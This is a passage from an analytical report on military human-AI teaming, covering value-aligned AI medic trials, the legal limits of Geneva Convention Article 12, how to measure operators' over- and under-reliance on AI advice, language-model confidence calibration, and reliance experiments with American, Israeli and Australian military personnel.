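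McVay and colleagues also ran a harder test of the attributes in virtual reality, where medics could move around and treat casualties in any order. The attributes measured beforehand predicted the order in which medics treated casualties, their evacuation decisions and their responses to threats. This suggests that the assessment captures more than how medics answer questions, although McVay and colleagues do not report effect sizes. The result does not show that these four attributes matter most. Two years into the programme, DARPA wrote in its *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that "we need to understand what to align to" and invited other ways of characterising people.

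### The British trial

In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with ITM's methods at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes how researchers measured participants' attributes, first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. They looked at merit, affiliation, and how participants weighed a patient's likely quality of life and remaining years. An AI system then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or differed from them. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only after the exercise that it was an AI.

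Hiding the AI from participants keeps their opinions of machines from affecting their responses, so any difference in how they judge the two lead medics should come from the medics' decisions. But it also limits how well the results apply in the field, where a soldier will know that the lead medic is software and may refuse to delegate to it even when its choices match his own. Researchers could measure this effect by showing the same decisions to two groups and telling only one that they came from an AI.

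Dstl's account contains no results. Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal that analysis was still under way, so the trial does not yet add to the evidence from the American medics.

### Trusted is not the same as right

Even a perfect correlation between alignment and trust would not show that the aligned software made good decisions. A system can match a medic on all four attributes and still misjudge how fast a patient is losing blood. McVay and colleagues describe their aim as "AI beyond competence", which assumes that someone has tested competence separately. ITM measures success by trust and delegation, but a buyer would also need to know how many casualties would survive.

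Matching someone's values does not always earn trust either. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot advising a person searching buildings for threats. At each building, the person could send in an armoured robot first, which was safe but slow. When the person and the adviser weighed safety and time differently, trust fell much more in missions where 70% of buildings held a threat than in those where 30% did. Trust was also generally low when both were extremely cautious, because the simulated person judged advice by its outcome and saw a warning about an empty building as wasted time. In an experiment with people on a high-risk mission, a robot that learned their values during the task gained more trust than one that did not adapt.

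Copying a person can also exaggerate their bias. Suppose a medic choosing between a comrade and a stranger with equal injuries picks the comrade in 70 cases out of 100. If that gives her an affiliation score of 0.7, and treating the comrade scores 0.9 while treating the stranger scores 0.1, the comrade is always closer to her score (a gap of 0.2 against 0.6), so the software would choose the comrade every time. Her mild preference would become a fixed policy in every machine that used her profile. Designers could reproduce the 70% by making the choice random with those odds, but few commanders would want to defend a lottery weighted towards their own troops.

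A profile also differs from commander's intent because it records how a person tends to decide, not the purpose of a particular operation. Turek argued in 2022 against building fixed risk values into software, because intent changes from one scenario to the next. For example, a medic who usually stays with her patients should search for more if her commander has just sent a second medical team to take over from her. Software set only to her profile would keep her where she was, so it also needs the commander's current orders and a rule that they take precedence over her habits.

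### When the match breaks the law

Two of the four attributes raise a legal problem. Under Article 12 of the 1949 Geneva Convention I, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The article also forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, race, religion and similar criteria. The ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, likewise interprets the rule as allowing priority for medical reasons but not for nationality.

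If a medic treats a comrade with a broken arm before an enemy soldier who is bleeding to death, she breaks the rule, and so does software that copies her. She would also break it if the second soldier came from another unit of her own army, since the broken arm is still less urgent. When two patients are equally urgent, the rule gives neither of them priority, but someone has to go first. Dstl tested affiliation only in this situation, "with all injuries being comparable". The definition that McVay and colleagues use is not limited to comparable injuries. Even among equally urgent patients, software that always put the enemy last would be distinguishing by nationality, and the pattern would be clear from its log.

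Merit focus can conflict with the rule more directly. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. The baseline model treats the thief first because of his injuries. When the model is set to a high value for moral desert, an earlier name for much the same attribute, it treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit". If both were wounded soldiers, Article 12 would require treating the thief first.

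The other two attributes cause less trouble. Personal safety concerns the risk a medic takes, not the order in which she treats patients. On the choice between searching and staying, the Convention requires armies both to look for the wounded and to care for them, and it lets people on the spot decide how to divide their time.

Military practice is less consistent than the treaty. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* observes that some rules for mass casualties require medics to get their own lightly wounded soldiers back into battle before treating more critical patients. *Clinical Partnering* describes policies that normally send local casualties to local hospitals, even when these are much worse than the international force's own. Pressure can also come from colleagues. In *Ethical challenges faced by French military doctors deployed in the Sahel*, a doctor recalls having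 25 consultation coupons for several hundred people, 30 of them dying children, while a nurse told him to take local soldiers. Software set to the nurse's priorities would also have selected the soldiers.

Such practices make it harder to argue that armies always follow Article 12, but they don't justify building a medic's loyalties into software. If an army claims an exception for military necessity, commanders and lawyers should write it down and answer for it. A medic's loyalty to her own company is not a military necessity. The order of treatment should therefore be a hard limit, like the one described for the convoy. The software would first sort patients by urgency and use the profile only for choices the law leaves open. It might then match some medics less closely, and they might trust it less, but an army should accept that. Measuring affiliation focus is still worthwhile, because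 a high score could show that a medic needs more training.

### The same decision for different reasons

Two medics may both treat a bleeding sergeant first, one because he will die soonest and the other because he belongs to her company. Their alignment score on that case would be perfect, but they would disagree if the sergeant had only a broken arm and a stranger was bleeding. If urgency and affiliation favour the same patient in 18 test cases out of 20, the medics will still agree at least 90% of the time. Testers therefore need many cases in which the possible reasons favour different patients.

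In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people care more about agreement on decisions or agreement on reasons. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, followed by eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. For someone who valued kindness above achievement, the replies were as follows.

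| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen as the one to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Matches decision only | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Matches reasons only | Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The percentages cover all eight dilemmas. People most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. Park and colleagues suggest that some were looking for an alternative they had not considered. However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire rather than asking, so some participants may have chosen that adviser because they agreed with its recommendation.

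When participants considered giving the same advisers new tasks, the preference for the third adviser disappeared. Many wanted no adviser at all: 12% refused one that they would only consult, 27% refused one that would draft a message for them to review, and 38% refused one that would act on their behalf. The military medics in the 85% result had to pick one of two systems. Some might have answered "neither" if they could, especially if they had known that both were AI. Everyday dilemmas are very different from triage, so the 38% is not an estimate for medics, but a trial of delegation should include the option to refuse.

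*From Talk to Triage*, which proposes a framework for this kind of alignment, recommends that researchers evaluate both an AI's values and its actions. Reasons are harder to evaluate than decisions, because a language model's written reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Kitware's method helps a little, because it calculates the choice from the scores using arithmetic that anyone can repeat. A reviewer can see that the corporal went first because of a high affiliation score, but can't be sure why the model gave him that score.

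### Can it still act as a check?

The closer a machine comes to deciding as its commander would, the less likely it is to detect her mistakes. Suppose a commander overlooks a serious problem in 20 plans out of 100. Software that independently misses 20% of problems would miss four of those 20. Software that repeats 80% of her oversights would miss 16. She might well trust the second system more, since it would disagree with her less often. Pfaff's "cognitive resonance" has the same weakness when it counts a match with a commander's expectations as a success.

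This objection applies mainly to the traits the software has copied. A system that shares a medic's attitude to risk can still catch a wrong drug dose, because the right dose doesn't depend on that attitude. But it is a poor check on whether she takes too many risks. An army should therefore decide what the software is for before deciding how closely it should match anyone. McVay and colleagues list emergency back-up as one use. A close match makes sense there, within the limits of the law, because if the lead medic is wounded, her team may want decisions like the ones she would have made. The army needs software with a different profile, or no profile, to review her plans while she is still making them.

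Adams and colleagues' method could serve both purposes because the scores stay the same when the profile changes. In the truck crash, the second medic's profile puts the corporal first. If her affiliation value drops from 0.9 to 0.2, the distances become 0.76 for the corporal and 0.51 for the other soldier, so the other soldier comes first. A screen could show her that her decision depends on favouring her own unit, and she could then consider whether she would defend it. As a possibility for future research, McVay and colleagues suggest that such systems could help people understand the trade-offs between courses of action.

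The adviser that matched people's reasons but not their decisions suggests another design, in which software uses the commander's own priorities to propose a different plan. If she wants to keep her medics with their patients because she puts saving lives first, the software could show that a second vehicle may hold three more casualties. Park and colleagues compare their adviser to a devil's advocate, but they measured which adviser people picked, not whether anyone reconsidered a decision. Software that constantly challenged a commander could also lead her to abandon a good plan. To test whether challenges help, researchers could plant errors in half of a set of plans and give some crews matched software and others software that challenges them. They would then count the bad plans each crew rejected and the good ones it wrongly gave up.

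## Measuring whether operators trust the machine the right amount

Evaluators need to count how often a crew rejects bad advice and how often it rejects good advice. This takes more work than asking the crew how much it trusts the machine, but it is necessary because a rise in trust can do harm as well as good. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), 20 doctors diagnosed patients with advice from a simulated AI assistant that was right about 71% of the time. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Raising trust across all cases would have led the doctors to reject fewer correct diagnoses but accept more wrong ones.

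In War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, two serving US officers and a think-tank fellow cite road safety research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and followed other cars more closely. A crew that hears its targeting software has improved may likewise check it less and lose some of the benefit. The essay recommends monitoring operators as well as the machine, much as air forces continually evaluate their aircrew.

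### Calibration, resolution and specificity

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the standard account of how much trust is appropriate. It covers calibration, which is the match between trust and what the machine can do, as well as resolution and specificity.

Resolution is how much an operator's trust changes as the machine's ability changes. Suppose software identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time in clear air and 65% in dust, and half of all days are dusty. An operator who always expects it to be right 80% of the time has the correct average, but she trusts it too little on clear days and too much on dusty ones. Her trust has zero resolution, and a test that compared only averages would miss the problem.

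Specificity has two forms. Functional specificity means trusting each part of a system according to its own record, since software that is good at finding vehicles may be bad at telling a tank from a tractor. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as conditions change, such as trusting the system less in heavy dust and more again once the air clears.

### Asking people and watching them

Trust questionnaires can miss large differences in how much people rely on a machine. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The system displayed an average confidence of 60% to one group, 70% to another and 80% to the third. The groups adopted its advice at rates of 40%, 57% and 70%, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly.

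An operator's general tendency to trust machines is also a poor guide to whether they will miss a machine's failures. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

Trust ratings can help predict how often an operator will follow the machine. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust from 0 to 10 after every case, and those who gave higher ratings switched to the AI's answer more often in the next case. The correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, although they come from averages at each trust level, which hide most of the variation between individual decisions. But trust ratings don't measure whether an operator follows the machine at the right times, and Raees and Papangelis (2026) reach much the same conclusion in *From Trust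 to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies.

### Answer, advice, revision

In the standard test, the operator studies a case and records an answer, sees the machine's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. Twenty of the 22 studies used a procedure of this kind. Without the initial answer, testers can't tell whether an operator followed the machine or would have given the same answer anyway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds this weakness in simpler measures. Even with the initial answer, testers can infer reliance only from cases where the operator and the machine first disagreed, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out.

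On a yes-or-no question, one side of every disagreement is right. This gives two rates:

- Over-reliance is the share of cases in which the operator switches to the machine's answer, out of those where she was right at first and the machine was wrong.
- Under-reliance is the share in which she keeps her own answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the machine was right.

Asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the machine's advice may make them look more careful than they are. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) suggests this step as a possible way to improve how people rely on advice, so a test that includes it may change the behaviour it measures. If crews in the field will see the advice immediately, testers should also give another group the advice immediately and compare the two groups' final scores.

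### A thousand identifications

Suppose two sergeants, Reyes and Cole, look at the same 1,000 images and decide whether each shows a military vehicle. Working alone, each sergeant is right 80% of the time. The software is right 90% of the time, and each sergeant's errors are independent of the software's. For each sergeant, both the sergeant and the software are right in 720 cases (0.8 × 0.9 × 1,000), only the software is right in 180, only the sergeant in 80, and neither in 20.

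If neither sergeant changes an answer the software agrees with, their scores depend on the other 260 cases. Reyes follows the software in 85% of the 180 cases where it is right and 50% of the 80 where it is wrong. The corresponding rates for Cole are 95% and 90%.

| Sergeant's first answer | Software's advice | What the sergeant does | Reyes | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | 153 | 171 |
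| Wrong | Right | Keeps the wrong answer (under-reliance) | 27 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches (over-reliance) | 40 | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the right answer | 40 | 8 |
| **Correct final answers, with the 720** | | | **913** | **899** |

Reyes does better than the software, which gets 900 right by itself. Cole does slightly worse, because her refusals to switch to its answer save eight right answers and lose nine. An operator beats the software only if she corrects its mistakes more often than she rejects its good advice. Reyes has an over-reliance rate of 50%, so she would beat the software with an under-reliance rate of up to 22%. Cole's over-reliance rate is 90%, so her under-reliance rate could be no higher than 4.4%, and it is 5%.

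How often an operator follows the software is, on its own, a poor measure of whether they trust it the right amount. Reyes follows it in 193 of the 260 disagreements, or 74%. An operator who followed it equally often but chose the cases at random would get about 874 answers right, 39 fewer than Reyes. The difference comes from resolution, meaning that Reyes follows good advice more readily than bad.

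Both rates are necessary, because an operator who ignored the software would have an over-reliance rate of zero and get 800 right. Yet 13 of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance. In their appendix, they also divide both counts by the total number of disagreements, which would lower Reyes's over-reliance rate from 50% (40 out of 80) to 15% (40 out of 260). A vendor could truthfully advertise the smaller figure, so a contract should specify the denominator.

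### When both make the same mistakes

Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because dust and camouflage make an image hard for people and software alike. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a formula for the number of cases in which both are wrong. For these two accuracies, it is 20 + 120ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The errors are independent when ρ = 0. At the maximum, about 0.67, the sergeant is wrong in every case where the software is wrong.

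Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between people and AI models, using judgements from 416 online raters on tasks such as recognising deception and unsafe plans. The table uses that figure for the sergeants, who follow the software at the same rates as before.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.41 | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 769 | 800 |
| Only the software right | 180 | 131 | 100 |
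| Only the sergeant right | 80 | 31 | 0 |
| Neither right | 20 | 69 | 100 |
| Reyes's final score | 913 | 896 | 885 |
| Cole's final score | 899 | 897 | 895 |
| Best possible score | 980 | 931 | 900 |

At a correlation of 0.41, Reyes does worse than the software, though she is no less careful, because she can correct fewer of its mistakes. If their errors overlap completely, she is wrong every time she refuses to switch. A buyer therefore needs to know how much the operators' errors overlap with the software's, as well as how accurate each is. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experimental studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

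They also derive a threshold for ρ above which no way of combining two answers and their confidence levels can help. The simple version of this threshold doesn't apply here, because it holds only for people and machines that are barely better than chance. For the sergeants it gives a threshold of 3.1, but a correlation can't exceed 1.

Advice from a model can itself increase the overlap between the model's errors and people's. In one comparison, Shi and colleagues showed raters a model's three best answers in random order. On questions the model got wrong, these raters' accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. On questions it got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. Overall accuracy barely changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it), so the average alone would have hidden the loss of nearly half the raters' correct answers on questions the model got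 wrong. The study did not establish that the help caused the difference, but the same pattern appeared with another model and another form of help.

Replacing the person with a second AI model might make matters worse, since the errors of the two models in the study were correlated at 0.60. It is also hard to instruct a model to make different mistakes from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested such instructions on forecasts, for example by asking for contrarian reasoning, and found them unreliable.

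### When one mistake is worse than the other

The scores so far weight every mistake equally, but firing on a bus is worse than letting a military truck escape. Suppose a commander and her legal advisers judge that firing wrongly is 20 times as bad as holding fire wrongly. If p is the probability that the vehicle is military, the expected harm is 20 × (1 − p) from firing and p from holding fire. Firing does less expected harm only when p is greater than 20/21, or about 95%.

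If wrongly attacking is k times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the threshold is k ÷ (k + 1). For a ship's crew facing a possible missile, failing to fire might be 20 times as bad as wasting an interceptor, so k would be 1/20 and the threshold would drop to 1/21, or about 5%. Choosing the ratio is a command decision, like choosing the value of the bridge. An attack that passes the threshold can still be unlawful.

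Suppose that half the vehicles in the images are military and that mistakes are equally common in both directions. When the software reports a military vehicle, it is then right 90% of the time, which is below the required 95%. If Reyes has independently reached the same answer, the figure rises to 97% (720 of the 740 cases in which they agree). But if their errors have a correlation of 0.41, it is only 92% (769 of 838), and she should hold fire. A rule such as "fire when the operator and the software agree" may therefore meet the standard in a calculation that assumes independent errors but fall short in dust, where their errors are correlated.

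The ranking of the two sergeants can also reverse when some mistakes do more harm than others. With independent errors, Reyes makes 87 mistakes and Cole makes 101. If 20 of Reyes's mistakes and five of Cole's are wrongful firings, and each wrongful firing counts as 20 times as harmful as any other mistake, Reyes's total harm is 467 (20 × 20 + 67) and Cole's is 196 (5 × 20 + 96). Testers should therefore report over-reliance separately for wrong advice to fire and wrong advice to hold.

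### The machine's own confidence

Many systems display a confidence level with each answer, and an operator who has to meet a 95% threshold will naturally look at it. The number helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with accuracy in 11 models, most of them now several generations old. Some questions asked for a person's likely age at death, so the true odds could be calculated from US life tables.

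| Models and questions | Stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All models, all questions | 88% | 79% |
| Five reasoning models, age at death | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Six chat models, age at death | 66.5% | 52.8% |
| All models, hardest questions on age at death | 34.2% | 9.6% |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were almost perfectly calibrated on average. Overconfidence was worst on the hardest questions, where an operator most needs a warning.

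A nine-point gap between the confidence software shows and its actual accuracy is enough to reverse a decision to fire. This example counts each wrongful attack as 20 units of harm and each failure to fire on a valid target as one. If the software shows 97% and is right 97% of the time, firing 100 times causes three wrongful attacks and 60 units of harm, compared with 97 units from holding fire every time. If it shows 97% but is right only 88% of the time, firing causes 240 units and holding fire causes 88.

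Operators are unlikely to notice unaided that a system's displayed confidence is miscalibrated. In the experiment with city photographs, only about a quarter of the people given a miscalibrated system noticed. The AI was equally accurate in all three groups, but its advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 points when the displayed confidence was calibrated, 7.2 points when it was too high and 6.5 points when it was too low.

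Calibration is still not enough. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes, a model that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but gives its right and wrong answers the same score. Software that is right 90% of the time and always shows 90% doesn't help Reyes find its 100 mistakes. Suppose instead that it shows 99% on 800 images and gets 792 of them right, and shows 54% on the other 200 and gets 108 right. It is still perfectly calibrated and still has 900 right answers, but 92 of its mistakes are now among the 200 images marked 54%. If Reyes would get 80% of those images right, using her answers for them would raise the total to 952.

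The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, so the more informative version of the software, at 0.058, beats the one that always shows 90%, at 0.090. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this score to test 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Five did worse than the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing among the four options and stating 25% each time. They stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but it and the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 0.103. The wide spread among the other models is better evidence that a buyer should test confidence separately from accuracy.

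How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also varies. For the two models Shi and colleagues tested, a randomly chosen right answer would have higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% and 68% of the time, where 50% is chance. Adjusting the confidence levels to improve calibration did not necessarily improve this separation.

### What the standard test leaves out

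Most tests let people take their time. In combat, an operator may trust the machine and intend to use it but, as Lee and See point out, not have time to switch it on. An operator who checks advice carefully may also answer too late. If 14 of Reyes's 913 correct answers came after the deadline, she would do worse than the software alone. A test for a time-critical job should therefore enforce the deadline and count late answers as failures.

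Software with the same accuracy gives less reliable warnings when military vehicles are rare. Suppose only ten of 1,000 vehicles are military and the software is still right 90% of the time for both kinds. It will flag nine military vehicles and 99 harmless ones, so a warning is right about 8% of the time. Even when Reyes independently agrees with a warning, it is right only 27% of the time. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* examines how such imbalances combine with people's tendency to neglect how rare something is. A test with equal numbers of military and harmless vehicles would not reveal the effect of rarity. Rare machine errors also make over-reliance hard to measure. If the software were right 99% of the time, only about eight cases in 1,000 would show whether Reyes over-relies on it.

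Reliance also changes with use, but Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure one-off interactions. An operator whose over-reliance rises from 20% in her first month to 80% in her third might average 50%, the same as Reyes, but by the third month she is much more dangerous. Srinivasan and Thomason followed people through 30 cases, but they revealed the correct answer after each one. A battle manager may never learn whether a target was what the software reported, so her trust may drift uncorrected.

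Testers can't calculate an over-reliance rate for advice on questions with no known right answer, such as what an enemy commander intends. They can still plant factual errors in that advice, such as a wrong fuel figure, and count how many the operators catch.

Finally, the usual test pairs one person with one machine, while a headquarters may have several people looking at the same screen. If three officers each accept half of all bad advice and judge it independently, all three will accept it one time in eight. If two of them defer to whoever speaks first, all three will accept it half the time. Lee and See note that reputation and gossip also affect people's trust in a system before they have used it. Testers should record each officer's answer before the group confers and again afterwards, to see whether discussion moves people towards the right answer or away from it.

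## Correcting too much and too little trust: experiments with soldiers

Most participants in the reliance experiments described so far were students, doctors or paid volunteers. Three recent studies tested military personnel, and their results look contradictory. American cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, Israeli personnel were reluctant to act on a machine's advice, and Australian trainee officers seemed to ignore it.

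### American cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile by comparing the wings and tail with a guide. After five practice pictures with feedback, they classified ten more, with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger.

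Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time and the public 11.6%. Summary tables elsewhere in the paper list these rates as 14% and 23%, with no explanation for the difference, but on either set of figures cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. Cadets switched more often for a well-tested adviser (8.5%) than for one still being tested (4.6%), while the public switched about equally often for both (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to the cadets.

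The paper's results table covers the easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's advice by looking carefully.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting a right answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The totals seem to include trials in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. The paper's statistical model estimates that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets' rate is less than half the public's on either measure.

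Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that cadets were just as reluctant as the public to accept good advice, but the numbers don't support this. The advice was correct in about half of the cadets' trials, or about 258. If cadets were as accurate on these pictures as in practice (77%), they would have started with a wrong answer in only about 60 of those trials, so they can't have refused to correct 229 mistakes. The count seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether people reject good advice, though it is good evidence about whether they follow bad advice.

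The comparison between the groups has problems too. The public got only 52% of the practice pictures right, and guessing would give 50%. People who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice, so their switching may have been sensible. After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex, the odds of a cadet following wrong advice were still only about 0.4 times those of a member of the public. The adjustment helps, but a score from five pictures is a rough measure of skill. The public also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but such knowledge may still affect how people respond to an AI adviser.

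West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the study had no comparison group of cadets without that teaching. It therefore can't show that the teaching caused the difference, although Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), implies that it did. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper, told Defense One more cautiously that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective" and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of today's military.

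The researchers also made the "extensively tested" adviser no more accurate than the other. Both were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing on a question with two possible answers. The cadets had no way of knowing this, and it was reasonable for them to prefer the tested adviser. But their preference means that officers may rely more on a system because someone has told them about its testing, whether or not the testing was any good.

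### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface of a real AI system that recommends targets and asked participants to decide on simulated strikes. The main result, described in Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), was that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software, especially when they expected heavy harm to civilians. Giving participants more detailed information removed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

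This is the largest of the three studies and the closest to a real targeting decision, and it contradicts the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But it compares approval of machine advice with approval of human advice, and people can defer too much to both. An officer who approved 95% of strikes recommended by colleagues and 90% of those recommended by software would show algorithm aversion on this measure, though she might be approving nearly everything without checking. To detect automation bias, researchers must include recommendations they know are wrong and count how often participants approve them.

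For the same reason, it isn't clear that reducing the aversion was an improvement. Suppose officers review 100 AI recommendations for strikes with high expected civilian harm, 90 of them sound. They approve 50, but would approve 60 if the same recommendations came from a colleague. An explanation then raises the 50 to 60. If the officers choose the extra ten no better than chance, about nine will be sound and one will be wrong. That one mistake outweighs the nine gains if a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as wrongly holding fire. If the explanation instead helps them pick out ten sound strikes, it is a clear benefit, yet the approval rate rises by the same amount. According to the study's abstract, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations", which would favour the second possibility, but in other experiments explanations made people accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

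Factors other than the quality of the evidence also influenced approval. In a comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a reader of the paper lists vengefulness towards the adversary, being male and holding conservative views as associated with approving more strikes. An explanation may make a vengeful officer more comfortable with a strike without improving her decision.

Aversion to AI might also restrain the use of force, but only slightly if software greatly increases the number of targets. In separate theoretical work with Yuval Shany, Shereshevsky argues that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or attack every target. Software removes much of that limit. In his illustration, a human-led process finds 100 targets a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day, or 18,250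 a year. If officers approved 60% of the human-found targets and only 50% of the machine's, they would still approve 9,125 strikes a year with the AI system, compared with 60 under the human-led process. An army that wants restraint therefore needs rules, and Shereshevsky suggests allowing strikes based on such software only against high-value targets, or presuming them unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm. He acknowledges that high-value targets would be hard to define, and that such rules might encourage the other side to hide among civilians.

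### Australian trainees deciding whether to shoot

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of software that draws boxes around objects on a screen and labels them. The researchers put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner operating a remote weapon 500 metres from a checkpoint, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person approached carrying a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone. To imitate the software, the researchers labelled some clips correctly and some wrongly by hand, and left others unlabelled. In August 2024, 54 trainees watched clear footage. The labels had no detectable effect, so in September the researchers blurred and darkened the clips and showed them to the other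 27 trainees.

| Labels on the screen | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant. With blurred footage, trainees did slightly better with wrong labels than with right ones, presumably by chance. The blurred round had only 108 decisions for each kind of label, so the margin of error on the difference between two kinds is about 12 percentage points. An effect of ten points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

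The object in the person's hands mattered far more than the label. One of the cameras had an unusual shape. When the person holding it wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the paper's statistical model implies that trainees shot him about 68% of the time in clear footage and 80% in blurred footage. With a correct label, which should have been most useful in this case, the model implies that they would still have shot him about 65% of the time in clear footage. The model estimates a single average effect of labels across all objects, so it could have missed a benefit limited to this camera, and the next experiment should test for one.

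Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot. They report that, when the footage was clear, trainees correctly held fire in 96.1% of the clips that called for it and correctly shot in 68.9% of the clips that called for shooting. The figures seem more likely to mean that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were right. If half the clips called for shooting, as the design suggests, the researchers' reading would give an overall accuracy of 82.5%, but the paper reports 77.6%, which fits the second reading. On that reading, the trainees were too quick to fire, and about three shots in ten hit someone who was unarmed. Trainees usually felt sure of their decisions, even the wrong ones.

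*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter article by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues on the same experiments, suggests why trainees ignored the labels. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and people tend to believe their own eyes over an unfamiliar device. Many trainees also reported that they stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake. This may have been good judgement, since about half the labels were wrong, but the same reaction would be a serious problem with software that was wrong once in 50 clips.

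### Why the results differ

The studies asked people to do different things and compared different quantities.

| | West Point | Israel | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Is this aircraft hostile? | Should this strike go ahead? | Shoot or hold fire? |
| What participants could check | The aircraft, against a guide | The intelligence supplied | The person on the screen |
| What researchers compared | Answers before and after advice | Approval of human and machine advice | Decisions with right, wrong and no labels |
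| Expected civilian harm | Not varied | Varied | Not varied |

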